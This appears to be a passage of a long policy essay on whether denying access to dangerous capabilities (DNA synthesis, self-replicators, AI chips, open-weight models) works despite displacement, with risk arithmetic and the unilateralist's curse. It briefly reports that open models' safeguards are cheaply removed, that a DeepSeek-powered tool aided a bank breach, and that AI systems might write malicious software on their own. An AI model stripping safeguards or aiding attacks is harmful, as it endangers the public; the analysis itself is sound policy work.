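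Suppose 80% of suppliers screen orders and catch 90% of the dangerous ones. A buyer who places a dangerous order with a randomly chosen supplier has a 72% chance of being caught. If the supplier only refuses the sale, the buyer can try again, and has about an 81% chance of success within five attempts. If the supplier also reports the order, an investigation may stop the buyer from trying again, which would keep the chance of success at 28%. Reporting is therefore at least as important as refusing.

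All this assumes that the buyer can't tell which suppliers screen. Someone who knew would go straight to one that doesn't, and the 80% that do screen would offer no protection. So Monrad and colleagues want enough secrecy to keep would-be attackers unsure. The same uncertainty protected buses without cameras from vandalism, though it may also fade if buyers learn more. Secrecy has a drawback too, because the public can't put pressure on careless suppliers without knowing who they are.

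A buyer might also split an order among several suppliers so that none of them sees anything alarming. An open letter in GEN, a biotechnology magazine, calls for mandatory record-keeping partly for this reason. Records would let investigators connect orders that seemed harmless separately, and the risk of being traced might deter some buyers. AI tools that design biological sequences could make some dangerous orders harder to recognise, and NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* (2026) describes a prototype watermark from Google DeepMind that would help suppliers identify AI-generated designs.

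Benchtop synthesisers are a different kind of alternate route because they make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory, so a supplier no longer sees each order. The new American policy moves the check into the machine. Machines bought by federally funded researchers must block any job that approved software has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use.

Gronvall objects that this applies only to new machines. Many older ones are already in use, and the policy encourages but doesn't require manufacturers to buy them back or offer trade-ins. Older cars without immobilisers posed the same problem. A rule like Western Australia's, which applied when a car changed hands, might help with second-hand synthesisers, though it wouldn't cover a laboratory that never sells its machine.

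Nobody has been able to measure displacement here the way researchers have for car theft, because known attempts to misuse synthetic DNA are too rare and tests with fake orders show how suppliers behave rather than what a real attacker would do next. Screening will probably stop careless or poorly informed people. Kevin Esvelt of MIT, whom Wang quotes, expects it to make misuse harder. A skilled person in a laboratory with an older machine would have more alternatives.

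### Proposals to restrain self-replicating machines

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer K. Eric Drexler described tiny factories that would assemble products molecule by molecule. He warned that if such machines could also gather materials and copy themselves in the open, they might outcompete plants and bacteria and spread too fast to stop, a scenario that became known as "grey goo." *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) cites an analysis by the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, which found that such a machine would need five capabilities in one small package, including mobility. Nobody has built one, and GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* found little consensus on whether the underlying technology is feasible.

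In February 1999 Drexler and others met in Monterey, California, to discuss how developers could avoid the danger. The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes nanotechnology, sponsored the meeting and published the resulting guidelines. *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* (Jacobstein, 2006) gives a later version. The guidelines' central principle is that no artificial replicator should be able to reproduce in a natural, uncontrolled environment. Designers could make their machines depend on instructions, energy or components that only an outside source provides, so that an escaped machine would stop working.

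This is an attempt to design a chokepoint into a technology that would otherwise have none. Like the check inside a benchtop synthesiser, it could be avoided by someone with enough skill to build a machine without the safeguard. It also relies on developers to follow the rules. The version from 2000 preferred self-imposed controls, modelled on the rules biologists adopted for genetic engineering in the 1970s, and left open whether stricter ones would be necessary.

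Drexler later revised his view. In *Safe exponential manufacturing*, Chris Phoenix and Drexler (2004) argued that molecular manufacturing would not need free-roaming replicators. A factory fixed to a desk could make products more efficiently, including parts for another factory, and would be no more likely to run out of control than any other industrial machine. Someone would therefore have to build a runaway replicator on purpose. Phoenix and Drexler were more worried about people using the factories to make weapons. Fixed factories would greatly reduce the risk of an accident, but they wouldn't solve the problem of access, because a customer could use one factory to make another and become a competitor, unless the design prevented it.

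Rothblatt proposes giving an international body the exclusive right to self-replicating technology. Member countries would prosecute anyone who broke the monopoly and screen customers for signs of misuse. The body could allow replicators to operate in the open, which the Foresight guidelines rule out. This arrangement would resemble the Nuclear Suppliers Group with a single supplier, and its success would depend on how quickly it could find violators.

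Writers on extraterrestrial life have considered an extreme version of the same problem. In 1980 the physicist Frank Tipler argued that a civilisation could explore the whole galaxy by launching one probe able to copy itself at each star. Since we see no such probes, he concluded that no other advanced civilisation exists. Carl Sagan and William Newman replied in 1983 that a prudent civilisation would refuse to build them, because it could never be sure of controlling the copies. But their argument requires every capable civilisation to refrain, since a single one that launched a probe would be enough to fill the galaxy. We can't tell from the absence of probes whether restraint works, because there may be no other civilisations or the probes may be impossible to build.

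### Why copying defeats supply control

Supply control depends on having few suppliers. When American officials closed a company that supplied methamphetamine producers, its customers couldn't use the chemicals they had already bought to make more of them. With a self-copying machine, every customer is a potential supplier. Starting from one machine, the number after n rounds of copying is

copies = 2ⁿ

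so ten doublings produce about a thousand machines and twenty produce about a million (1,048,576). If each round took a week, a single escaped machine would become a million in less than five months.

Seizing copies does little to limit their number. Suppose the authorities destroyed 99% of those million machines. About 10,000 would remain, and they would pass a million again within seven doublings. To keep the number from growing, the authorities would have to destroy half of all copies after every doubling, for as long as any survived. Real machines would eventually run short of materials, energy or space, but they could do great harm before then.

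Copying also makes an escape more likely, even if the safeguards on each machine are almost perfect. If each machine has a one-in-a-million chance of escaping, the chance that at least one of a million machines escapes is about 63%.

Copying is most dangerous when the copies need nothing scarce. Centrifuge designs spread through Khan's network, but each buyer still had to build a plant, find uranium and run the machines for long periods. Stolen AI model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI system) are as easy to copy as a centrifuge design, but they also need equipment to run. A replicator that needed only sunlight and common minerals would not be limited in this way, and its copies could replicate just as freely.

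Pathogens already come close to this. DNA screening can stop someone from obtaining the first sample, but it can't stop a virus that is already spreading between people. From then on, the only way to stop the copying is to slow it until each infection causes fewer than one new infection on average. Gronvall therefore wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness alongside screening. Vaccines and preparedness would also help in a natural pandemic, or if an attacker found a route that nobody had thought to block.

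## Can access to computing power be denied?

Governments can keep large amounts of computing power away from a rival, as the United States has tried to do to China since 2022. Keeping the resulting AI models away from a rival is much harder. Developers need fewer calculations each year to train a model of a given ability, and once someone publishes a finished model, other people can use it without training one. Denying computing power is therefore much more effective against someone who wants to build the most capable models first than against someone content to have a similar model later.

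### Why chips look like a control point

Training a large AI model takes data, algorithms, skilled people and an enormous number of calculations on specialised chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) made the early case for concentrating on the chips. People can copy and share data, algorithms and finished models, but chips are physical objects, so a supplier can refuse to sell them and an official can count them. Training a leading model also requires thousands of chips at once, in a data centre that is hard to hide because it uses so much electricity.

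Very few firms can supply these chips. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, the American company Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre AI chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactured most of the advanced ones, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML made. Those machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop, so a blocked buyer could not quickly find another source.

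Sastry and colleagues compare computing power to uranium. The comparison works well for export controls and inspections, but less well over time, because a bomb always needs a minimum amount of fissile material, whereas the computation needed for a given level of AI ability keeps falling. They list this among the limits of their own proposal, along with specialised models that could be dangerous despite needing few chips, and the incentive that controls give a blocked country to build a separate supply chain.

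Governments could instead regulate how people use finished models. Sastry and colleagues think this would not be enough for the most severe risks, because one copy of a model runs on relatively few chips and someone could steal a model that its developer had kept private. They would therefore also regulate training, but not small-scale computing.

### How the controls have changed

The US Commerce Department restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Nvidia designed a chip, the H20, that complied with them. In April 2025 the department began requiring a licence for the H20 too, but it lifted the restriction in July. China then restricted imports of the chip.

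Rules for other countries changed just as often. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have created a worldwide licensing system for chips and controlled some model weights. The Trump administration said in May that it would not enforce the rule, and in December it announced plans to let China buy Nvidia's H200, which McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, calls the most powerful AI chip ever approved for sale there.

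In 2026 the controls became tighter again. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that on 31 May the department confirmed that sellers need a licence to supply a Chinese company's subsidiary anywhere in the world. Some officials disputed whether there had ever been a gap to close. A much broader rule took effect on 19 November. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it made four main changes:

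- Exporters need a licence for chips that they know a data centre will use to provide "significant" computing power to companies from China or other countries under an American arms embargo. The threshold is equivalent to about 760 of Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022 that analysts use as a unit of computing power.
- Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer is a qualifying American company.
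- Chip factories and packaging firms have fewer ways to rebut the presumption that an advanced chip from an unapproved designer is a restricted data-centre chip.
- The department repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights.

More changes may follow. The White House economic adviser Kevin Hassett said on 29 November that Washington would tighten the controls if it confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China (Tao, 2026, *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*). These reversals make the controls difficult to evaluate, because no version has lasted long enough to allow a clean comparison of before and after.

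On 16 October 2026, China published its own draft export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some models, AI agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) explains that the draft covers running restricted models on computers abroad, but not foreigners' use of them through websites and apps. The government said the controls were partly meant to prevent misuse, such as AI systems writing malicious software on their own. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) adds that the draft would ban the export of core technology from large models trained on sensitive national data. Technology that is already public would be exempt.

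### Smuggled chips

*Diversion and resale* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, gives the most detailed estimate of smuggling. It concludes that smugglers brought China the equivalent of about 660,000 H100s through the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The middle figure is roughly a third of China's computing power, but only about 3% of the world's.

The range is wide because nobody knows what share of smuggling is detected. Public allegations, many not yet proved in court, add up to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI assumed that investigators and journalists had detected between 10% and 80% of the total. It then combined the result with a separate estimate of the resale market inside China.

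CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, gives a median estimate of about 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024, and Epoch AI estimates 169,000. Epoch AI borrowed part of its method from CNAS, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Trade records provide a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Such records can disagree for reasons other than smuggling, but the gap is large.

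Epoch AI estimates that smuggling tripled from 2024 to 2025, partly because tighter controls made it more profitable. Resellers could charge up to twice the manufacturer's price, much as drug suppliers could charge more during a chemical shortage.

How far smuggling defeated the controls depends on how many chips China would have bought without them. Epoch AI's figures imply that chips China bought legally or made itself provided about 5.5% of the world's computing power at the end of 2025, and smuggled chips another 3%. As an illustration, if China would have had 25% without the controls, smuggling made up for about 15% of the shortfall. If it would have had only 15%, smuggling made up for nearly a third. In both cases, displacement through smuggling is substantial but well short of total.

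### Rented computing power abroad

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy a leading Nvidia chip could generally rent time on one in another country. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* describes this gap. Criminologists would call this spatial displacement, except that the work moves abroad to chips that are already there.

Few figures show how much computing power Chinese companies rented. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* reports two estimates of China's total. One analyst added up chip shipments, smuggling, domestic production and rented Western computing, and got about 2.7 million H100-equivalents. Another estimated how much computing China's AI industry needed and got 2.8 million, with a good deal of guesswork. Epoch AI's figures imply about 2 million inside China at the end of 2025. The difference between the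 two totals and Epoch AI's figure suggests that Chinese companies rented about as much as they smuggled, but it could also come from the different methods.

Renting should be easier to restrict than smuggling, because a data centre is a large legitimate business that depends on American chips. Operators that already served Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or cut off access. In early findings summarised in AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), the research firm SemiAnalysis counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule. The firm thinks Chinese developers may respond by training models at home and running them in foreign data centres. If so, the rule would increase demand for chips inside China, whether smuggled or home-made.

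### Home-made chips

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, remains far behind Nvidia. In a September 2026 report, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips this year, against Nvidia's 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much weaker, so it will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia (the equivalent of about 880,000 H100s, against 23 million).

The main shortage is high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy. If Huawei could use only Chinese-made memory, its output might stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Export controls also prevent its manufacturing partner from buying the most advanced chipmaking machines. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to remain three to four years behind until at least 2030.

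In an earlier forecast, SemiAnalysis calculated that China's advanced factories could make tens of millions of Huawei processors a year if they made nothing else. This seems much more optimistic about Chinese production, but it is compatible with Epoch AI's view that Huawei will run short of memory first, because the figure covers only processors.

Chinese developers have begun to use these chips for important work. When DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released its V4 model in April 2026, it said it had optimised the model for Huawei's chips, and Reuters later reported that some of the training had run on them. Cunningham, in *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, points out that "training" covers the expensive first stage and several cheaper ones, and that Huawei did not specify which stage used its chips. Huawei also runs a data centre in Inner Mongolia, which Epoch AI's *Huawei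 Horinger* puts at 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre.

### Do the controls build up a rival?

Supporters of the controls cite these numbers as evidence that the controls work. Since 2022, about 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and 10% to China, by Epoch AI's count of trade and production records. McGuire argues that Huawei cannot catch up with Nvidia and that Washington should keep the controls. Reuters, in a story carried by AsiaOne, reports that the controls have so far helped keep the American companies Anthropic and OpenAI in the lead, although Chinese rivals are finding ways to narrow the gap.

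Critics reply that the controls give Chinese chipmakers a protected market. Nvidia told investors that it was "effectively foreclosed" from selling data-centre chips in China, according to Tom's Hardware. The research firm Bernstein estimated that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market could fall from 66% in 2024 to about 8% in the coming years, while another firm, TrendForce, expected domestic suppliers to win around half of the high-end market in 2026. Chinese analysts whom Tao quotes in the state-run Global Times also expect a faster shift to domestic chips. Once those chips are good enough, the United States will have lost both the sales and its ability to restrict China's supply. According to Kemp, something similar happened with gas centrifuges, which governments could restrict only until ordinary manufacturing caught up.

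The two sides partly rely on different measures. A Chinese company can win half of its home market while China has much less computing power than it wants. There can also be a shortage now and a stronger competitor later.

It is harder to know what would have happened without the controls. When Washington relaxed them, Beijing restricted imports of the H20 and told technology companies to use Nvidia hardware only in their overseas operations. Loosening the controls therefore does not reliably restore China's dependence on American chips. But the earlier controls may have caused Beijing's response by convincing it that American supplies were unreliable.

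For the period up to 2030, at least, current evidence supports the claim that controls delay access to computing power better than the claim that they achieve nothing. It is much less informative about the 2030s, when Huawei hopes that a method of stacking processor layers will partly make up for its older machines.

### Training with fewer chips

An actor can also wait until training needs less computing power, because researchers keep finding algorithms that reach the same ability with fewer calculations. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 estimate that the number of calculations needed falls about threefold each year.

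Suppose a model takes 1,000 units of computing power to train, and an actor has only one. If efficiency improves g-fold each year, the requirement after t years is 1,000 / gᵗ units. The actor can train the model once this falls to one, so

t = ln(1000) / ln(g)

With threefold improvement, that takes 6.3 years. With 1.5-fold improvement, it takes 17.

| Actor's share of the required computing power | Years to catch up at 1.5-fold | Years to catch up at 3-fold |
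|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 5.7 | 2.1 |
| One hundredth | 11.4 | 4.2 |
| One thousandth | 17.0 | 6.3 |

Each tenfold cut in an actor's access to chips adds the same delay, which is only 2.1 years if algorithmic efficiency triples annually. Slowing the improvement in algorithms can therefore delay the actor more than denying it another large batch of chips. The delay is shorter if the actor also acquires more chips. An actor that starts with a thousandth of the computing power it needs catches up in 3.9 years if its computing power doubles and efficiency triples every year.

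The formula assumes that the actor learns of each improvement as soon as anyone does. A developer that keeps its methods secret would slow the others down. Progress is also uneven. Scher and colleagues note that the transformer, the design behind most current language models, reduced the calculations needed by a factor of 7.2, which is nearly two years of average progress at once.

Catching up in this sense means reaching the level where the leader started. The leader can use the same improvements and will probably have moved on. The controls can therefore still help a government stay ahead of a rival even as training becomes cheaper, but if the government wants to keep a particular dangerous ability away from everyone, they only delay its spread. Whether that delay justifies the controls depends on how people use the time.

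### Downloading a finished model

Someone who downloads a model does not need to train one. Many developers, especially in China, publish "open-weight" models, whose weights anyone can copy and run. Once people have copied the weights, the developer cannot take them back.

On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two committees of the US House of Representatives published a report on American companies that use Chinese open-weight models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that the practice was already widespread and hard to track, because the models were cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the leading American ones. Its examples were Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Airbnb's assistant runs on a customised version of Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, and handles about 80,000 customer interactions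 a day, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had paid a Chinese developer, so there was no sale to license or block.

These companies chose the Chinese models on price and convenience and could have bought an American service instead, so they are not blocked actors. Their experience still shows that a downloaded model can replace one that would have been expensive to train. The chairs point out that users can adapt a model, rename it and build it into other products, which makes copies much harder to find than equipment.

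The report's most important evidence for access denial concerns Zhipu, a Chinese developer on an American trade blacklist. In September 2026 an American AI company reported that Zhipu's newest open-weight model was about as good at building complete cyberattacks as Mythos Preview, an American model that five months earlier had been judged too dangerous for general release. People can remove an open model's safeguards cheaply. The chairs cite public reports that a hacker who breached several large South Korean financial institutions that autumn used a tool powered by a DeepSeek model.

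The five-month lead is shorter than the gap in computing power would predict. The United States has roughly seven times as much computing power as China, which amounts to a lead of about 1.8 years under the catch-up formula if improvement is threefold a year. The comparison is rough because national totals do not show what any one developer used, but it suggests that Chinese developers have other ways to make up for scarce chips. The chairs say federal investigators found that major Chinese developers had trained on the outputs of American models, which let them copy abilities that others had paid to develop.

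*US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists some of the report's twelve recommendations, including barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building an American open-weight alternative. These measures might reduce American dependence on China, the chairs' main concern, but they would not keep capable models from criminals, who could download the American one instead.

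Neither US nor Chinese export rules close this route. The US has just repealed its control on model weights, and China's draft rules would exempt anything already public and simplify licences for open-source exports.

Computing power still limits what people can do with a downloaded model. One person can run a copy on fairly few chips, but running a million copies at once takes a large data centre. Chip controls can therefore hold back a government that wants to automate much of its economy or its military research, but they offer little protection against a small group that needs a capable model only once.

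### Proposals for a cap on training

Export controls by one country leave everyone else free to train models, so some researchers have proposed an international limit on the computing power any developer may use to train a model. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, drafted a treaty with such a limit. Aguirre (2023), in *Keep the Future Human*, suggested creating an agency, similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, that could lower the limit as algorithms improved. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a "Compute Pause Button" that would work through hardware mechanisms or control of the chip supply.

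Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit, produced one of the most detailed proposals. They want to prevent superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until researchers know how to make it safe. The United States and China would lead a coalition that aimed to include every country. The draft measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic:

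| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |

These limits are strict. DeepSeek's R1 model, released in early 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, four times the proposed maximum. Scher and colleagues chose a low figure because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model.

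The draft deals with each alternate route differently. Governments would counter smuggling by locating existing chips and tracking new ones from the factory. Anyone with chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Inspectors there would check how the chips were used, whether the user owned or rented them. Home-made chips would be less of a problem than they are under American controls, because China would be enforcing the agreement rather than trying to escape it. Countries outside the agreement would face export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment.

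Better algorithms are the hardest workaround to prevent. Sixteen H100s would take about two years to train a model with 10²⁴ operations, assuming they ran at half their maximum speed on 8-bit numbers. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, after six years the same chips could train an equally capable model in about a day. The limit on unmonitored chips would have to fall by the same factor each year, until it covered ordinary home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those, and think it would be wrong to try.

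They therefore propose to ban some AI research as well. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to it. They would check compliance through intelligence gathering, interviews and protection for whistleblowers. In the earlier example, a ban that slowed progress from threefold to 1.5-fold a year would extend the delay from 6.3 years to 17. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that restricting research is normally a bad idea and that governments could abuse these powers, but they argue that a race to superintelligence would concentrate power even more.

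Agreement between the two leading countries would be necessary but not sufficient. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that a joint pause without worldwide enforcement might last a couple of years. They also accept that, because their plan leaves chips in existence, a country that broke the agreement could start training quickly. If the chips and factories were dismantled, a defector might need a decade or more to rebuild them, but people would lose the safe uses of AI that the plan tries to preserve.

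Such a cap would work only if governments act before someone trains and releases a dangerous open-weight model. The draft would let people keep using existing models, and nobody could recall the published ones. Governments would also have to act before models can do AI research themselves, because those models could find better algorithms without a large training run. Scher and colleagues say that if governments act too late, they would have to control how people run models as well as how they train them, which would require more invasive measures.

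## Is partial displacement acceptable when one success cannot be undone?

Partial displacement is acceptable if blocked actors turn to something people can recover from, but much harder to accept if even one of them could reach the same irreversible result by another route. For an act such as starting a pandemic, officials need to know how likely it is that nobody succeeds. The average number of successes is a poor guide to safety because the first one may do irreversible harm.

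### Why a 95% reduction can leave a 39% risk

Suppose 200 would-be defectors, people ready to break a restraint that others keep, each have a 5% chance of success by the easiest route. On average ten succeed, and at least one almost certainly does. The authorities then block that route. Three-quarters of the defectors give up, and the other 50 switch to a harder route with a 1% chance of success. The expected number of successes falls from 10 to 0.5, which is a 95% reduction. The chance of at least one success is

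chance = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

where n is the number of people who try and p is the chance that each succeeds. With 50 people and a 1% chance each, it is still 39%.

When each person's chance is small, the result depends almost entirely on the expected number of successes, n × p:

| Expected successes | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|
| 10 | 99.995% |
| 5 | 99.3% |
| 1 | 63% |
| 0.5 | 39% |
| 0.1 | 9.5% |
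| 0.01 | 1% |

Cutting the expected number of successes from 10 to 5 barely changes the chance of at least one, whereas cutting it from 0.1 to 0.05 nearly halves that chance. If a dangerous act is easy and many people want to do it, controls have to prevent a very large share of successes before the risk falls much. When only a few people could do it and each would probably fail, even a modest cut in the expected number reduces the risk by nearly the same percentage.

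The first example also assumed that most people give up. Suppose instead that five determined actors each have a 5% chance of success by the main route, and all of them switch to an alternative with a 4% chance. The risk of at least one success falls only from 23% to 18.5%, so the displacement objection is almost right about this group. Even so, cutting the risk of an irreversible catastrophe by four percentage points could be worth far more than preventing many burglaries.

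Real populations probably contain both amateurs and experts. If 195 amateurs have a 1% chance each and five experts have a 10% chance each, the risk of at least one success is 92%. A control that stops every amateur and no expert prevents 97.5% of attempts but leaves a risk of 41%.

Uncertainty about the technology can make partial reductions look even weaker. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom considers weapons that individuals could easily use, and the few people who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. He estimates that halving the number of such people might reduce the risk by only 5% or 10%. Nobody knows whether it would take one of them, a hundred, or many thousands to cause a catastrophe, and Bostrom treats each order of magnitude as roughly equally likely. Halving their number is a small change on that scale, so it would seldom bring the number below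 what a catastrophe requires.

### Small risks over many years

Even a yearly risk of 0.5% adds up to a 63% chance of at least one catastrophe over 200 years. If controls cut the yearly risk to 0.05% and keep it there, that chance falls to 9.5%. A control that works well for a few years and then fails lowers it much less, because the yearly risk then returns to 0.5%.

Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, combines time with the number of capable actors. If E actors could each end civilisation, and each has a probability P of doing so in any year, the chance of surviving y years is

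survival = (1 − P)^(E × y)

The chance of survival drops to one half after about 0.7 / (E × P) years. Doubling the number of capable actors therefore halves that time.

*On the Unimportance of Superintelligence* (2021) applies this formula to an engineered plague, and assumes that each capable actor has a one-in-a-million chance of causing one each year. It counts how many people and families could afford to do so at different prices. The last column follows from the formula:

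| Cost of the capability | People and families who could afford it | Years until the risk reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | about 24 | about 29,000 |
| $10 billion | 228 | about 3,000 |
| $1 billion | 2,755 | 251 |

If 180,000 people had the capability, the time would be 3.8 years. Sotos found about that many scientists who published at least five papers on genetic techniques over eight years, though he says far fewer engineer organisms.

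The one-in-a-million figure is an assumption that no data could confirm, so these numbers are useful for comparing policies but not as forecasts. In this table, making the capability ten times more expensive multiplies the expected time by about twelve, even if some of the remaining actors are as determined as before.

### What if the attempts are not independent?

All these calculations assume that each person's chance of success is independent of everyone else's. That is unlikely when everyone has switched to the same route. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the alternative route works at all, and that if it does, each of the 50 people who try it has a 10% chance of success. The expected number of successes is still 0.5, but the chance of at least one is only about 10%, because about five people would succeed if the route worked and none would if it didn't. In that case the 39% figure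 is about four times too high.

People can also learn from each other's failures. If lessons from early attempts raise the average chance of success from 1% to 2%, the chance that at least one of 50 people succeeds rises from 39% to 64%. The first failed attack with a new weapon might teach others as much as the first successful bypass of the engine immobiliser did.

The same caution applies to risk over time. Suppose the yearly risk is fixed at either 1% or zero, and nobody knows which, but the two are equally likely. The average is 0.5%, but the risk over 200 years is 43%, not the 63% that a constant yearly risk of 0.5% would give. Sotos suggests that allowing P to vary would always make survival less likely. That is true if some actors are more dangerous than others. For example, a single capable actor who is certain to act makes disaster certain. But if all actors share one rate and nobody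 knows what it is, survival is more likely than the average rate implies.

The yearly risk could also fall. If it starts at 0.5% and halves every 20 years, the total risk never exceeds about 14%, however long civilisation lasts. Keeping the risk falling is therefore more important than keeping it low, which is a reason to care about what people do while a control is still working.

### The unilateralist's curse

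The number of capable actors matters even if none of them means any harm. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) imagine several people who could each take an action that affects everyone. Each wants what is best for everyone but has to estimate whether the action would do more good than harm. If it would be harmful, most will probably see this. But the action will still go ahead if just one person badly overestimates its benefits, and the more people there are, the more likely this is. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse.

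In their model, each person's estimate is the true value plus a random error. If the true value is −1 and the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, each person has a 16% chance of wrongly thinking the action is worthwhile. The chance that at least one person makes this mistake is about 50% with four people, 58% with five and 97% with twenty. The formula is the same as for the defectors, except that p is now the chance of an honest mistake.

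"The Unilateralist's Curse" gives real examples, including Thomas Austin, a landowner who released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia in 1859 because he thought they could do little harm. Many other people could have released rabbits there but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. Another example is *The Progressive*, an American magazine whose staff pieced together how a hydrogen bomb works in the late 1970s and published it because they thought nuclear secrecy did more harm than good. Four governments are thought to have known the secret by then, and all of them had kept it.

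The curse also affects suppliers. If ten companies can each publish the weights of a dangerous AI model, the most optimistic of them decides for everyone. Access denial helps by reducing the number of people who could cause the harm through a misjudgement. Displacement threatens this benefit less than it threatens the benefit of stopping criminals, because someone who thinks an action is only mildly beneficial has little reason to look for another way to do it.

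Bostrom and colleagues also suggest remedies that leave the number of actors unchanged. People can share their evidence, take a vote, or follow existing laws and customs. Biologists did something similar in 1974, when they paused research on recombinant DNA until they could agree on safety guidelines at a conference the following February. Someone who cannot consult the others can still demand stronger evidence before acting. In one version of the model, the only person able to act should go ahead if the estimated value is above zero, but if four people are able to act, each should do so only if the estimate is above one standard deviation.

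*Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* stresses that the unilateralist's curse doesn't affect every kind of agent, because rational ones can correct for it. But the correction usually requires some idea of how many others could act, which gets harder to know as a technology spreads. It also doesn't stop people who want to cause harm.

A more serious objection is that many people who defied their peers turned out to be right. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. Bostrom and colleagues accept that history does not clearly support their principle, and *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* emphasises this concession. But the historical record is weaker evidence about irreversible acts, because people could repair the damage from most past mistakes, and a mistake that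 ended civilisation would have left nobody to record it. The objection is a good reason to limit the principle to actions that might be catastrophic and not apply it to ordinary dissent.

### What partial denial can still achieve

The calculations so far apply only when the alternative route leads to the same result, and often it doesn't. A group that fails to obtain a pathogen may use a bomb instead, which could kill many people but would not spread from city to city. This would be horrible, but it is benign displacement by Barr and Pease's standard. Access denial can therefore succeed without preventing violence, if it moves attackers from irreversible methods to ones that society can survive.

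Denial can also push people onto slower routes that are easier to detect. Suppose the five determined actors need two years to complete the alternative, and the authorities have a 5% chance of discovering each of them in any month. Each actor would then have a 29% chance of escaping detection. If the 4% chance of success applies only to those who escape, the risk that at least one succeeds falls from 18.5% to 5.7%. On a route that took one month, the same surveillance would have only a 5% chance of catching each actor. If the authorities are looking, delay alone can therefore prevent some attacks.

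Delay is also useful if people spend the time on defences. Suppose a technology carries a yearly risk of 2% once it spreads, and defences that remove the risk take ten years to build. If the technology spreads at once, the total risk before the defences are ready is 18%. If controls hold it back for six years, only four dangerous years remain and the total risk is 8%. If nobody builds any defences, the same six-year delay reduces the total risk over 200 years from 98.2% to 98.0%.

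Several writers recommend treating access denial as a way to gain time. Esvelt, in *Delay, Detect, Defend*, expected that within a decade tens of thousands of skilled people would have access to the information needed to cause a pandemic single-handedly. He therefore wants to delay misuse while building systems that can reliably detect new pathogens and prevent nearly all infections. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) similarly argues that restricting the spread of AI becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and also blocks beneficial uses, so society should learn to suffer less harm from a given level of access. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the period between an ability's first appearance and its spread to almost anyone who wants it.

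How much a buffer achieves depends on how fast defenders can work. When Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release in April 2026, it gave about 50 organisations access so they could find flaws in important software first. In June, Anthropic predicted in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that many other companies would have similar models within 6 to 12 months. But Zhipu's open-weight model ended the head start after about five months, as Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026).

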